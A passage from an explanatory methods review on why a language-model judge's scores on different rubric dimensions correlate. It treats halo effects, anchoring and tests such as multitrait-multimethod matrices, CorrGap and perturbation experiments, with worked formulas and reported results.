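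Scores on two dimensions may correlate because the names of the dimensions overlap in meaning. "Punctual" and "reliable" both depend partly on how late a person tends to be, so ratings of the two correlate. Similarly, a summary that leaves out the main event is both less complete and less relevant. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, note that the boundaries between such dimensions can be unclear. This kind of correlation comes from the rubric, and a careful human rater's scores would show it too.

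A general impression may affect both scores. People who like someone rate that person higher on every desirable trait. Leising and colleagues distinguish two versions of this effect. The liking can be unrelated to the traits being rated, or it can come from one of them, as when people overrate someone's intelligence because of an attractive face. A judge might similarly overrate the accuracy of a text because it reads smoothly.

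A judge may also have a constant bias, such as scoring every text high. This bias cannot make a single judge's scores correlate across dimensions, but it can create a correlation when a researcher pools scores from several judges. Suppose that coherence and accuracy are uncorrelated in each of two judges' scores, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but one judge scores everything 2 points lower than the other. In the pooled data, the two dimensions correlate at .50.

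With language models, an earlier score in the same output can also influence a later one.

Leising and colleagues also give formulas for the size of each effect. When two ratings share a single influence, their correlation is the product of its effects on them, with all variables in standard-deviation units. If that influence affects both ratings with a strength of .7, they correlate at .49, whether it is a fact about the person or the rater's liking for that person.

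### A formula for the observed correlation

These influences can operate at the same time. Suppose that a judge's scores for two dimensions of a text are

$$X_1=T_1+bH+sE_1,\qquad X_2=T_2+bH+sE_2$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the true qualities, $H$ is the judge's general impression and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are noise. Each of these has a variance of 1. The true qualities correlate at $\rho$, which includes any overlap in meaning, and everything else is independent. The constants $b$ and $s$ set the strength of the impression and the noise.

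The variance of each score is the sum of the variances of its parts, $1+b^2+s^2$. The covariance of the two scores includes only what they share, which is $\rho$ from the true qualities and $b^2$ from the impression. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

$$r=\frac{\rho+b^2}{1+b^2+s^2}$$

Very different judges can produce the same value. In the table, "noise share" is the part of a score's variance that comes from noise.

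| Judge | True correlation $\rho$ | Impression $b^2$ | Noise $s^2$ | Observed correlation | Noise share | Correlation without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .72 | 0 | .20 | .60 | 17% | .72 |
| B | .20 | 1.30 | .20 | .60 | 8% | .65 |
| C | .20 | 1.86 | .57 | .60 | 17% | .72 |

Judge A shows no halo effect. Judge B's scores on each dimension depend more on its overall impression of the text than on the text's quality on that dimension. A researcher who sees only the correlation of .60 cannot tell the two judges apart.

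Repeated runs reveal the noise share, which separates A from B but not A from C, because A and C have the same noise share and the same observed correlation. The formula also assumes that noise is independent across dimensions. If a judge writes all its scores in one output, a first score that is high by chance may raise the others, in which case noise increases the correlation.

A narrow range of texts usually lowers the correlation between dimensions. Each true quality can be modelled as the sum of a common part, with variance $\rho$, and a part specific to its dimension. If all the texts come from one strong system, the standard deviation of the common part may halve, which cuts its variance to a quarter. Judge A's correlation then falls from .60 to .27. Judge B's falls only to .57 if its impressions vary as much as before, but to .27 if their standard deviation also halves. By contrast,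 Sunkavalli spread the sample of Brazilian essays over the whole range of human scores, which probably makes the dimensions correlate more than in an ordinary batch.

The formula treats the impression as independent of the text's real qualities, which is often unrealistic. If coherence and accuracy are unrelated, and a judge scores coherence perfectly but scores accuracy as the true accuracy plus half the coherence, the two scores correlate at .45. The correlation is the same whether coherence creates a good impression or the judge's first score carries over to its second.

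### True and illusory halo

Researchers who study human raters have argued about this ambiguity for a century. Thorndike inferred halo from correlations that were very high and very even. Evenness is a reasonable clue, because we would expect intelligence to correlate more with technical skill than with reliability, while a general impression could raise all the ratings alike. But a real common cause can also produce even correlations.

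Cooper (1981), in *Ubiquitous Halo*, distinguished true halo, the correlation between qualities that really go together, from illusory halo, the correlation that the rater adds. In the formula, $\rho$ represents true halo and $b^2$ illusory halo. This work still influences how researchers set up language models as judges. For instance, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike and Cooper to justify having a model judge one criterion at a time.

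*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) challenged the idea that halo is a common error with known bad effects. Research had failed to separate true from illusory halo, and it was often unclear whether halo made ratings worse. The paper proposed a moratorium on using halo statistics as outcome measures in applied research.

The formula supports their scepticism about the statistics. The observed correlation can even be lower than the true one when a judge has halo, which happens whenever

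$$b^2(1-\rho)<\rho s^2$$

If the true correlation is .72 and the noise variance is .20, an overall impression with half the variance of true quality still leaves the observed correlation slightly below .72. A judge's scores can therefore match the true correlation despite substantial halo, if noise lowers the correlation as much as halo raises it.

The harm from the halo effect also depends on how people use the scores. If the general impression matches the overall quality of the texts, the effect may do little damage to a ranking by total score. It does more damage when a teacher uses the separate scores to decide whether a student should work on grammar or on argument.

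### Does the first score affect the next?

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, so they were in effect almost the same score, while those of human experts correlated at .315. If .315 were the true correlation and there were no noise, the impression in the formula would need about 30 times the variance of true quality to produce a correlation of .979.

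The human figure is probably lower than the true correlation, because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Even so, two different qualities are unlikely to correlate at .979.

Stureborg and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, meaning that the first score pulls later ones towards it. But a general impression formed before the model writes any score would create the same pattern. Their second experiment tests anchoring more specifically. They moved coherence to different positions in GPT-3.5's output and measured how well the coherence scores matched the expert scores. The rank correlation was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it came second, .359 third and .368 fourth. A decline is consistent with interference from earlier scores, but this one is small and not quite steady.

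*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a low earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

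The texts stayed the same, so their quality cannot explain the drop. But the experiment supports carry-over between dimensions only indirectly. The added score was an overall score for an earlier attempt, and the model had not just generated that score itself. Some of the effect may come from the other added information. More importantly, when Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that selected models gave to each possible score, the presence of the added block mattered much more than the value of the earlier score. Carry-over would create a correlation between dimensions only if the second score rose and fell with the first. A fixed drop after any earlier score would leave the correlation unchanged.

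### Principal components and factor models

With more than two dimensions, researchers usually start from the correlation matrix, a square table of the correlations between all pairs. A common summary of it is the first principal component. This is a weighted sum of the standardised dimension scores, with the weights chosen to make its variance as large as possible for weights whose squares add up to 1. If all $p$ dimensions correlate equally at $r$, its share of the total variance is

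$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}$$

If every pair among five dimensions correlates at .60, the first principal component accounts for 68% of the variance. If the correlations differ but average .60, it accounts for at least 68%. Principal component analysis requires no assumptions about what causes the correlations, and it produces a first component for any set of scores. Even with five completely unrelated dimensions, the first component would account for 20% of the variance.

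A factor model does make an assumption about where the correlations come from. With one general factor $G$, the standardised score for dimension $d$ is

$$X_d=\lambda_dG+u_d$$

The loading $\lambda_d$ measures how strongly the dimension depends on the factor, and $u_d$ contains everything specific to that dimension, including noise. The model assumes that these specific parts are unrelated, so the correlation between two dimensions equals the product of their loadings. If every correlation is .60, every loading is $\sqrt{.60}$, or about .77.

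The model returns the loadings and a measure of how well these products reproduce the actual correlations. The fit is informative only with four or more dimensions, because three loadings can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations. A bad fit shows that some dimensions have more in common than the general factor explains. Even when the fit is good, it doesn't show what the general factor is. Judges A, B and C in the table above all have loadings of .77, although the general factor is real quality for A and mostly an impression for B and C.

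A bifactor model adds factors for groups of similar dimensions. Take a rubric with three dimensions for language and three for content, where dimensions correlate at .70 within a group and .50 between groups. Each score then depends on the general factor and on the factor for its own group:

$$X_d=\lambda_dG+\gamma_dS_{g(d)}+u_d$$

Here $S_{g(d)}$ is the factor for the group that dimension $d$ belongs to, and $\gamma_d$ is its loading. In this model, all the factors are unrelated. In this example, the general factor accounts for 50% of the variance of each score, the group factor for 20%, and the specific part for the remaining 30%.

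A bifactor analysis often reports omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. In the example, this share is .77. The group factors can account for some of the overlap in meaning between dimensions, such as what grammar and vocabulary share with each other but not with accuracy. The general factor is still ambiguous. A rubric with five dimensions also barely provides enough scores to estimate such a model.

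In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare answers to the 500 difficult user questions in Arena-Hard Auto on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above .93. There were also high cross-loadings, meaning that criteria depended on several factors at once. They call this "factor collapse" and draw the strong conclusion that the judges cannot distinguish the criteria.

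The correlations alone do not establish this. A better system may well give answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, and correctness and completeness overlap in meaning. Without human scores on the same criteria, there is no estimate of how much of the correlation is legitimate. Feuer and colleagues report that scoring each criterion separately did not change the ranking of systems, so they don't attribute the correlations to scoring all the criteria in a single output. But the ranking could stay the same even if the correlations between criteria fell.

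Another of their results doesn't fit a simple halo effect. If one overall verdict affected every criterion, the criterion scores should predict that verdict well. The scores explained about 74% of the verdict's variance for GPT-4o mini, but only about 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. The DeepSeek judge's final verdict is apparently not what its criterion scores have in common.

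Model ratings sometimes show little correlation across dimensions. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared human and model ratings of feedback for students. Several dimensions correlated positively in the 200 human ratings, while most pairs had correlations near zero in the 2,000 model ratings. The model may have distinguished between the dimensions, but a lot of noise or very little variation in the scores could also produce low correlations. The paper also fitted five factors to each set of ratings with Varimax rotation. Varimax favors factors that each affect only a few dimensions strongly, so it tends to divide a general factor among several smaller ones, which makes it a poor way to check for halo.

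### What several raters can add

Personality researchers have gone further in working out what their general factor contains. Leising and colleagues describe a 2012 analysis in which Chang and colleagues combined 45 samples of personality ratings. Ratings of different traits correlated at .16 when they came from the same acquaintance, but at only .04 when they came from different acquaintances. Most of what the traits seemed to share was therefore specific to the rater.

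The wording of the questions also affects how strongly scores correlate. Bäckström and Björklund rephrased personality questions to sound less flattering or critical, and omega hierarchical, a measure of the general factor's strength, dropped from .53 to .27. Pettersson and colleagues used sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". Their general factor grouped the favourable words together even when they had opposite meanings, as "assertive" and "modest" do. This grouping is easier to explain by people's opinions of themselves than by their real behaviour.

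One could do the same with language models by correlating one judge's coherence scores with another judge's accuracy scores. This would exclude any impression that only one of the judges has. But Leising and colleagues point out that if most raters like the same people, that shared liking still makes the traits correlate, and so does any overlap in meaning between the trait words. If two language models both give higher scores to polished prose, one model's coherence scores would correlate with the other's accuracy scores even if neither had seen the other's scores.

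### Correlations of Rasch residuals

Sunkavalli measured halo in the essay audit with a statistic that also relies on several raters. It uses the residuals from the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each essay a single quality value based on the whole panel's scores. Sunkavalli divided each residual by its expected standard deviation, correlated each judge's residuals between each of the ten possible pairs of the five dimensions, and averaged the results.

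Suppose the model predicts a score of 120 on each of an essay's five dimensions, and a judge gives it 80 on all of them. All five residuals are negative. If this judge's residuals on other essays also have the same sign across dimensions, the average correlation is high. The average correlation thus measures whether a judge that departs from the panel on one dimension of an essay departs in the same direction on the others.

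The correlation between residuals is closer to halo than the raw correlation is, but it can be too low or too high. It misses any impression that the whole panel shares, because that impression becomes part of the essay's estimated quality. It also includes some real patterns in the essays. An essay's grammar and vocabulary can both be unusually good for its overall level, and even a perfect judge would then have positive residuals on both.

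The result also depends on which other raters are in the calibration, the set of scores used to fit the model. A simpler additive model shows why. Let each rater's score be the essay's quality, plus that rater's private impression of the essay with variance $v$, plus a separate error on each dimension with variance 1. Estimate the essay's quality as the average over $n$ raters and $p$ dimensions, and subtract it from the scores. The residuals for two dimensions then correlate at

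$$\frac{v\left(1-\frac1n\right)-\frac1{np}}{v\left(1-\frac1n\right)+1-\frac1{np}}$$

The table uses five dimensions and $v=1$, so the same rater has the same halo in every row.

| Raters in the calibration | Residual correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −.25 |
| 2 | .29 |
| 13 | .48 |

With a single rater, that rater's impression becomes the estimate of quality, so subtracting the estimate removes all the halo. The correlation between the residuals is then negative, because the five residuals must add up to zero. With two raters, each impression makes up half of the estimate. With 13, a rater's own impression hardly affects the estimate, so nearly all of it stays in the residuals. Comparing a value from a calibration of two raters with one from a calibration of 13 is therefore a poor way to tell which raters have more halo.

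### The audit's halo estimates

On the Brazilian essays, the raw correlations between dimensions averaged .48 to .79, depending on the judge. These averages imply that the first principal component accounts for at least 58% to 83% of the variance in a judge's scores. In the human reference scores, the correlations averaged .64, well inside the judges' range, so the raw correlations are no evidence that the judges differ from people.

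The residual correlations ranged from .15 to .49, with a mean of .26:

| Judge | Residual correlation | Correlation with human totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 2 Lite | .49 | .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .38 | .50 |
| Nova Pro | .38 | .51 |
| Qwen3 32B | .38 | .49 |
| Nova Lite | .25 | .47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .22 | .55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .22 | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .20 | .53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .19 | .52 |
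| Llama 4 Maverick | .16 | .53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .15 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .15 | .51 |

Nova Pro and Sonnet 4.5 agree equally well with the human totals, but Nova Pro's residual correlation is more than twice as high. Validating a judge on total scores would not reveal this difference.

All six Anthropic models have low residual correlations, between .15 and .22. These models may separate the dimensions better than most of the others, but their correlations may also be low because they make up half of the judges. If related models rate essays similarly, the calibration counts much of what their ratings share as essay quality and removes it from their residuals. The human reference had a residual correlation of .48, but it was the only set of human scores in this calibration.

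Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained people, but the Brazilian essays have no identified raters, so the comparison used two English sets whose trained raters had scored several traits of each essay. These raters' residual correlations were .00 to .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, averaging .148 overall. The judges' mean was .264, which is .116 higher and just over the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. Only five of the twelve judges exceeded the margin individually, and the plan had not specified a rule for passing.

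This comparison mixed different essays, languages and rubrics. After a reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had eleven model judges score the traits of the English essays in another 7,700 calls, and calibrated them together with the two human raters for each essay set.

| English set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

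The result reversed. On both sets, no judge had a higher value than the person with more halo, and on set 8 only Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between the two people. The same human scores that had given values of .00 to .26 when calibrated on their own gave .36 to .59 when calibrated alongside other scores.

Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved. The check was exploratory, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way. The calibration may also have favoured the judges, since models supplied eleven of the thirteen sets of scores for each essay. An impression that the models shared would largely count as essay quality, while one that only the two people shared would remain in their residuals and look like halo.

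## Testing whether each dimension is scored on its own

A judge's scores alone can't show whether it rates each dimension separately. The same correlations between scores can arise whether the texts' qualities really vary together or the judge relies on a general impression. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by comparing the judge's scores with human scores for the same texts. They can also damage one quality of a text, or show the judge an earlier score, and record how the other scores change.

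### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check whether a psychological test measures the trait it is named after. Researchers measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For a language model judge, the traits are the dimensions it scores, and the methods are the judge and human raters.

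Take judge B from the previous section, whose scores on two dimensions correlate at .60 although the true qualities correlate at only .20. Suppose that people score the same texts without any halo, and that true quality makes up 80% of the variance in their scores. The same formula, extended to two raters, gives this matrix:

| | Judge, coherence | Judge, accuracy | Humans, coherence | Humans, accuracy |
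| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, coherence | (.92) | | | |
| Judge, accuracy | .60 | (.92) | | |
| Humans, coherence | .57 | .11 | (.80) | |
| Humans, accuracy | .11 | .57 | .16 | (.80) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two repeated sets of scores. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper, lists rules for reading such a matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest values. The judge's correlation with humans on the same dimension (.57) should be higher than its correlation with them on a different dimension (.11). It should also be higher than the correlation between different dimensions scored by the same rater. Judge B fails this last rule because its coherence scores correlate more strongly with its own accuracy scores (.60) than with human coherence scores (.57).

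Judge A passes, because its scores also correlate at .60 but it has no halo. The next table compares judges A and B and adds a case in which the humans have the same general impression as judge B.

| Case | Judge, different dimensions | Judge and humans, same dimension | Judge and humans, different dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge B, humans without halo | .60 | .57 | .11 |
| Judge A, humans without halo | .60 | .82 | .59 |
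| Judge B, humans with the same halo | .60 | .91 | .59 |

The matrix distinguishes judge A from judge B only if the humans don't share judge B's impression. If they do, judge B passes every rule and looks better than judge A.

A fixed cut-off can also give the wrong answer. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used the matrix to check personality questionnaires that language models had filled in, and required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by more than .40 on average. If we apply this threshold to the correlations between judge and humans, judge B passes with a difference of about .45 and judge A fails with .23. The threshold makes sense for traits that should be nearly independent, but the qualities of a text are often correlated.

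*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's scores with human scores on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. GPT-3.5's scores for one dimension sometimes correlated better with human scores for another dimension than with human scores for the same one, as with fluency and relevance. Its scores on different dimensions also mostly correlated more strongly with one another than the human scores did.

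Unreliable human scores could produce the first result even if the judge were perfect. Suppose that true fluency and true relevance correlate at .60. Suppose also that true fluency accounts for only 30% of the variance in human fluency scores, perhaps because nearly all the summaries are fluent, while true relevance accounts for 90% of the variance in human relevance scores. A perfect judge's fluency scores would then correlate slightly more with human relevance scores (.57) than with human fluency scores (.55).

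Studies of language model judges rarely test whether a judge scores each dimension on its own. Chehbouni and colleagues note that most validation concerns convergent validity, which here means agreement with humans on the same dimension. Much less of it concerns discriminant validity, the lower agreement expected across different dimensions.

### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi object that this kind of comparison is coarse. A judge's coherence scores can correlate best with human coherence scores and still depend partly on fluency. Their alternative, CorrGap, looks for texts on which such a dependence would do the most damage. It works like this for one target dimension, say relevance:

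1. Convert the human reference scores on every dimension to percentiles. A 4 counts as low on a dimension where most texts get a 5.
2. For each text, take the difference between its percentile for relevance and the average of its percentiles for the other dimensions, ignoring the sign.
3. Take all the texts with the same reference score for relevance and split them in half by the size of this difference. Repeat for every reference score, and pool the halves into a small-difference group and a large-difference group.
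4. Correlate the judge's relevance scores with the reference in each group. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, again ignoring the sign.

Suppose two summaries both have a reference score of 3 for relevance, but one is average in every other way and the other is beautifully written. A judge that gives extra relevance points for good writing will score the first about right and the second too high, so its correlation with the reference should be lower in the large-difference group. Splitting the summaries within each reference score gives both groups the same distribution of reference scores. Otherwise one group could have a narrower range of scores, which would lower its correlation for reasons unrelated to the judge.

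To see how large CorrGap might get, suppose coherence and accuracy are unrelated and both are spread evenly over the scale. Suppose also that a judge scores coherence as true coherence plus half the accuracy. The judge's scores then have a correlation with true coherence of .98 in the small-difference group and .83 in the other, so CorrGap is .15.

Li and Chaturvedi validated the measure by applying it to FactScore, a judge whose scores on one dimension should depend little on the others. FactScore breaks a summary into single facts, checks each against the source article and reports the proportion that the article supports. It never rates the summary as a whole, so good prose should hardly affect the score. They compared its consistency scores for the SummEval summaries with those from Analyze-Rate, in which a judge writes a short analysis and then gives a score.

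| Model | CorrGap, FactScore | CorrGap, Analyze-Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .059 | .205 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .056 | .120 |
| Qwen3 32B | .050 | .224 |

All of the Analyze-Rate gaps were statistically significant, but none of the FactScore gaps were. When the researchers left out the control for reference scores, the FactScore gap was significant for two of the three models.

They also made artificial judges by altering the human scores. In one version, each score randomly moved up a point, moved down a point or stayed the same. In another, which created an artificial halo, each score moved up if the text did better on the other dimensions than on the target, and down if not. When a third of the scores came from the second version, CorrGap detected the halo on three of the four datasets, but not on the smallest, which has only 140 texts. This is a fairly easy test, since the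 artificial halo and CorrGap use the same percentiles.

On pure noise, the p-values averaged 24% when they should average about 50%, which is a little worrying. Each p-value is the share of 1,000 random splits that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The average would be this low if the researchers counted only gaps in the same direction as the observed one. In that case, the test would give false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

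### Where CorrGap can mislead

CorrGap only detects an influence that is related to the reference scores on the other dimensions. Suppose a second judge's coherence scores include an influence unrelated to either quality, such as a liking for a certain tone, that varies as much as half the accuracy did. Its correlation with true coherence is .89 in both groups, so its CorrGap is zero, yet overall it agrees with true coherence exactly as well as the judge with a CorrGap of .15. If the liking for this tone raises all of the judge's scores, the judge has a halo that CorrGap can't detect. CorrGap also misses judge B's halo, which the matrix showed.

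The human reference may also have a halo. To check this, Li and Chaturvedi compared the agreement between annotators in the two groups and found it similar. They reason that a halo would affect annotators to different extents, which would lower their agreement on texts with large differences. But if all the annotators give the same extra credit for good writing, they will agree just as well in both groups. A judge that gives the same extra credit will then match the reference in both groups too, so its CorrGap will be zero.

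Random errors in the reference can create a gap even when the judge has no halo effect. If good qualities tend to occur together, a summary's 5 for relevance is more likely to be too high by chance when its other scores are poor. A perfect judge will therefore disagree with the reference more often in the large-difference group. If two normally distributed qualities correlate at .60, and 70% of the variance in the reference scores is true variance, even a perfect judge would get a CorrGap of about .06. A noisier reference would produce a larger gap. The agreement check doesn't help here either, because the average of several annotators' scores can be too high by chance even when they disagree no more than usual.

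With the same summaries and the same reference, FactScore's gaps were only .05 to .06, so noise in the reference doesn't easily explain the gaps of .12 to .22 for the general-purpose judges. But this comparison covers only one dimension of one dataset.

### Ten models on four datasets

Li and Chaturvedi then applied CorrGap to SummEval's news summaries, Topical-Chat's conversations, Hanna's stories and OpinSummEval's summaries of reviews. The four datasets have 18 dimensions in total. The table gives the results for Analyze-Rate, with a separate call for each dimension. Agreement is the average rank correlation with the human scores.

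| Judge | Agreement | Average CorrGap | Significant dimensions, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Prometheus 14B | .26 | .142 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .43 | .150 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .37 | .157 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .40 | .161 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | .41 | .164 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .27 | .166 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .37 | .168 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .42 | .183 | 13 |
| Qwen3 14B | .41 | .187 | 13 |
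| Ministral 3 14B | .36 | .217 | 15 |

Of the 180 gaps, 118 were significant. Even a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce only 18 on average. In every significant case, the judge agreed less with humans in the large-difference group. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would errors in the reference. Results were similar with two other procedures, one that asked for a score directly and one in which a grader and a critic debated the score.

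Noise in a judge's scores shrinks its CorrGap, so the table is not a good ranking of how well the judges separate dimensions. If a judge has correlations of .60 and .40 in the two groups, and added noise halves both, the gap falls from .20 to .10. A judge that scored at random would have no gap. M-Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation, has the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest agreement with humans. GPT-5.4 mini's result is more impressive because its gap is nearly as small and its agreement with humans is the highest.

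The gaps vary far more between dimensions than between models. Averaged over three of the larger models, CorrGap was .34 for the fluency of the news summaries and .32 for their coherence, but .05 for the relevance of a story to its prompt and .015 for how engaging a conversation was. Relying on a particular dimension therefore requires testing that dimension.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. If you add spelling mistakes to a text and its score for factual accuracy falls, the mistakes caused the fall, however strongly spelling and accuracy are correlated in ordinary texts.

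Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, so that the originals would be good enough for damage to lower their quality. GPT-4 then damaged each text in 18 ways, and the researchers checked a sample of the changes. GPT-3.5 scored the texts on 11 criteria, such as grammaticality and simplicity, before and after the damage. The table shows how many points its average scores fell.

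| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The conflicting facts are the clearest case of spillover. One summary was about a man who had heard that other brands were better than Apple and that a Samsung tablet would be cheaper. In the damaged version, he avoided Samsung, and Apple was the best brand. This is still good English, but such changes lowered grammaticality scores by 2.78 points on average, about three quarters as much as spelling mistakes did. Uncommon phrases, by contrast, mainly lowered simplicity scores, as they should.

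Putting the sentences in the wrong order barely affected the other scores, but it barely affected the coherence score either, which is a different failure. Damage that a judge doesn't detect can't affect its other scores, so a test of this kind has to check both that the score for the damaged dimension falls and that the other scores stay about the same.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation, did worst on both. These models are old, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current ones.

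The spillover seems to come from how the models read a text. The judge scored one criterion at a time, so its score for one criterion could not have influenced its score for another. The spillover also persisted when the researchers left the criterion empty, which suggests that grammar and contradictions affect the model's evaluation whatever it is supposed to rate.

The main difficulty is damaging one dimension without affecting the others. Replacing a true statement with a false one arguably also makes a summary less informative, so some of that 2.52-point fall may be justified. Hu and colleagues had 40 people judge which criteria each change in a sample should affect. When people were given detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. Li and Chaturvedi add that some dimensions, such as the relevance of a summary, are hard to damage in isolation.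 The experiment also uses rather drastic errors, and a judge that lowers unrelated scores in response to these might still separate the dimensions of ordinary texts fairly well.

Later work has turned the two checks into general measures. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which cites Campbell and Fiske, calls them sensitivity (damaged texts get lower scores) and stability (equally good versions of a text get the same score). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) criticises studies that test only edits that should leave a verdict unchanged, a test that a judge could pass by giving every text a 3.

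Another test keeps the text and changes the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from the HealthBench collection, with responses from Gemma and LLaMA, and used a small Mistral model to reverse the meaning of each criterion. A response judged to meet the original criterion should then be judged not to meet the reversed one. This happened in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma responses and 32.2% of those with LLaMA responses.

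Some of the reversals may have been faulty, since a model with seven billion parameters wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively. Still, faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain a rate of 16.8%. The result fits what Hu and colleagues found for empty criteria. A judge may assess the response as a whole and pay little attention to the criterion.

### Earlier scores and later ones

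Stureborg and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979 because the score it gave first pulled the second towards it. If an earlier score has this effect, the later one must rise and fall with it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a low earlier score in the prompt lowered most models' scores. In one test, the exact value of the earlier score also mattered. They had GPT-4.1 score a single summary many times with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 in the prompt, and tried two instructions that might reduce the effect.

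| Instruction | Average drop from showing an earlier score | Rise in the new score per point of earlier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Analyse each criterion separately before scoring | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning removed the dependence on the earlier score's value but not the drop. Asking for an analysis of each criterion made both effects larger, even though one might expect careful reasoning to make the judge more independent. These results come from one model and one text, and in a similar test on a creative-writing task, the earlier score's value made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's score probabilities.

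An effect of 0.27 points per point is too small to explain the .979 correlation by itself. If two sets of scores were unrelated and equally variable, adding 0.27 times each score in the first set to the matching score in the second would produce a correlation of only about .26.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 classified 219 of them with and without a wrong label in the prompt. The researchers picked each message's wrong label at random from the two possible ones. Including the label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% and raised the share of messages for which the model chose that label from 11.4% to 18.7%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the label.

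None of this directly tests carry-over between dimensions. A direct test would replace the coherence score in the judge's output with a random number, then let the judge go on to score consistency. If the consistency scores correlated with the random numbers, only carry-over could explain it.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the other dimensions. Hu and colleagues found that this brought only slight and unstable improvements. Li and Chaturvedi tested it with newer models and compared it with several alternatives, including their own method, DimCheck.

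DimCheck edits the judge's reasoning. The judge first writes its analysis of the target dimension, as in Analyze-Rate. The same model then goes through the other dimensions one at a time. Each time, it receives the analysis and the definitions of both dimensions, and deletes any evidence that concerns the other dimension but not the target. In one analysis of a summary's relevance, it deleted a remark that the information was not well organised. Finally, the judge gives a new score based on the text and the edited analysis.

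| Average CorrGap | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate call for each dimension | .183 | .161 | .164 |
| Separate calls, told to ignore other dimensions | .186 | .163 | .161 |
| All dimensions in one call | .189 | .152 | .205 |
| Separate calls with DimCheck | .164 | .142 | .139 |

Instructing the models to ignore other dimensions made practically no difference. DimCheck reduced CorrGap slightly for all three models, by 10% to 15%, while agreement with humans stayed about the same. All four SummEval dimensions still had significant gaps with every model. DimCheck is also slow. With Llama 3.3 70B, scoring SummEval took about 20 minutes and editing the analyses took another 120, although a small model trained for the editing cut the editing time to about 20 minutes.

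The gain was small even though DimCheck edited 56% to 84% of the analyses, depending on the model, and human annotators mostly agreed with its choices. Only 8% to 10% of the scores changed. The judge still has the full text when it gives the new score, so poor organisation can still affect that score after a remark about it is deleted. FactScore avoids this by checking single facts instead of rating the whole summary, but it works only where a dimension can be broken down into checkable facts.

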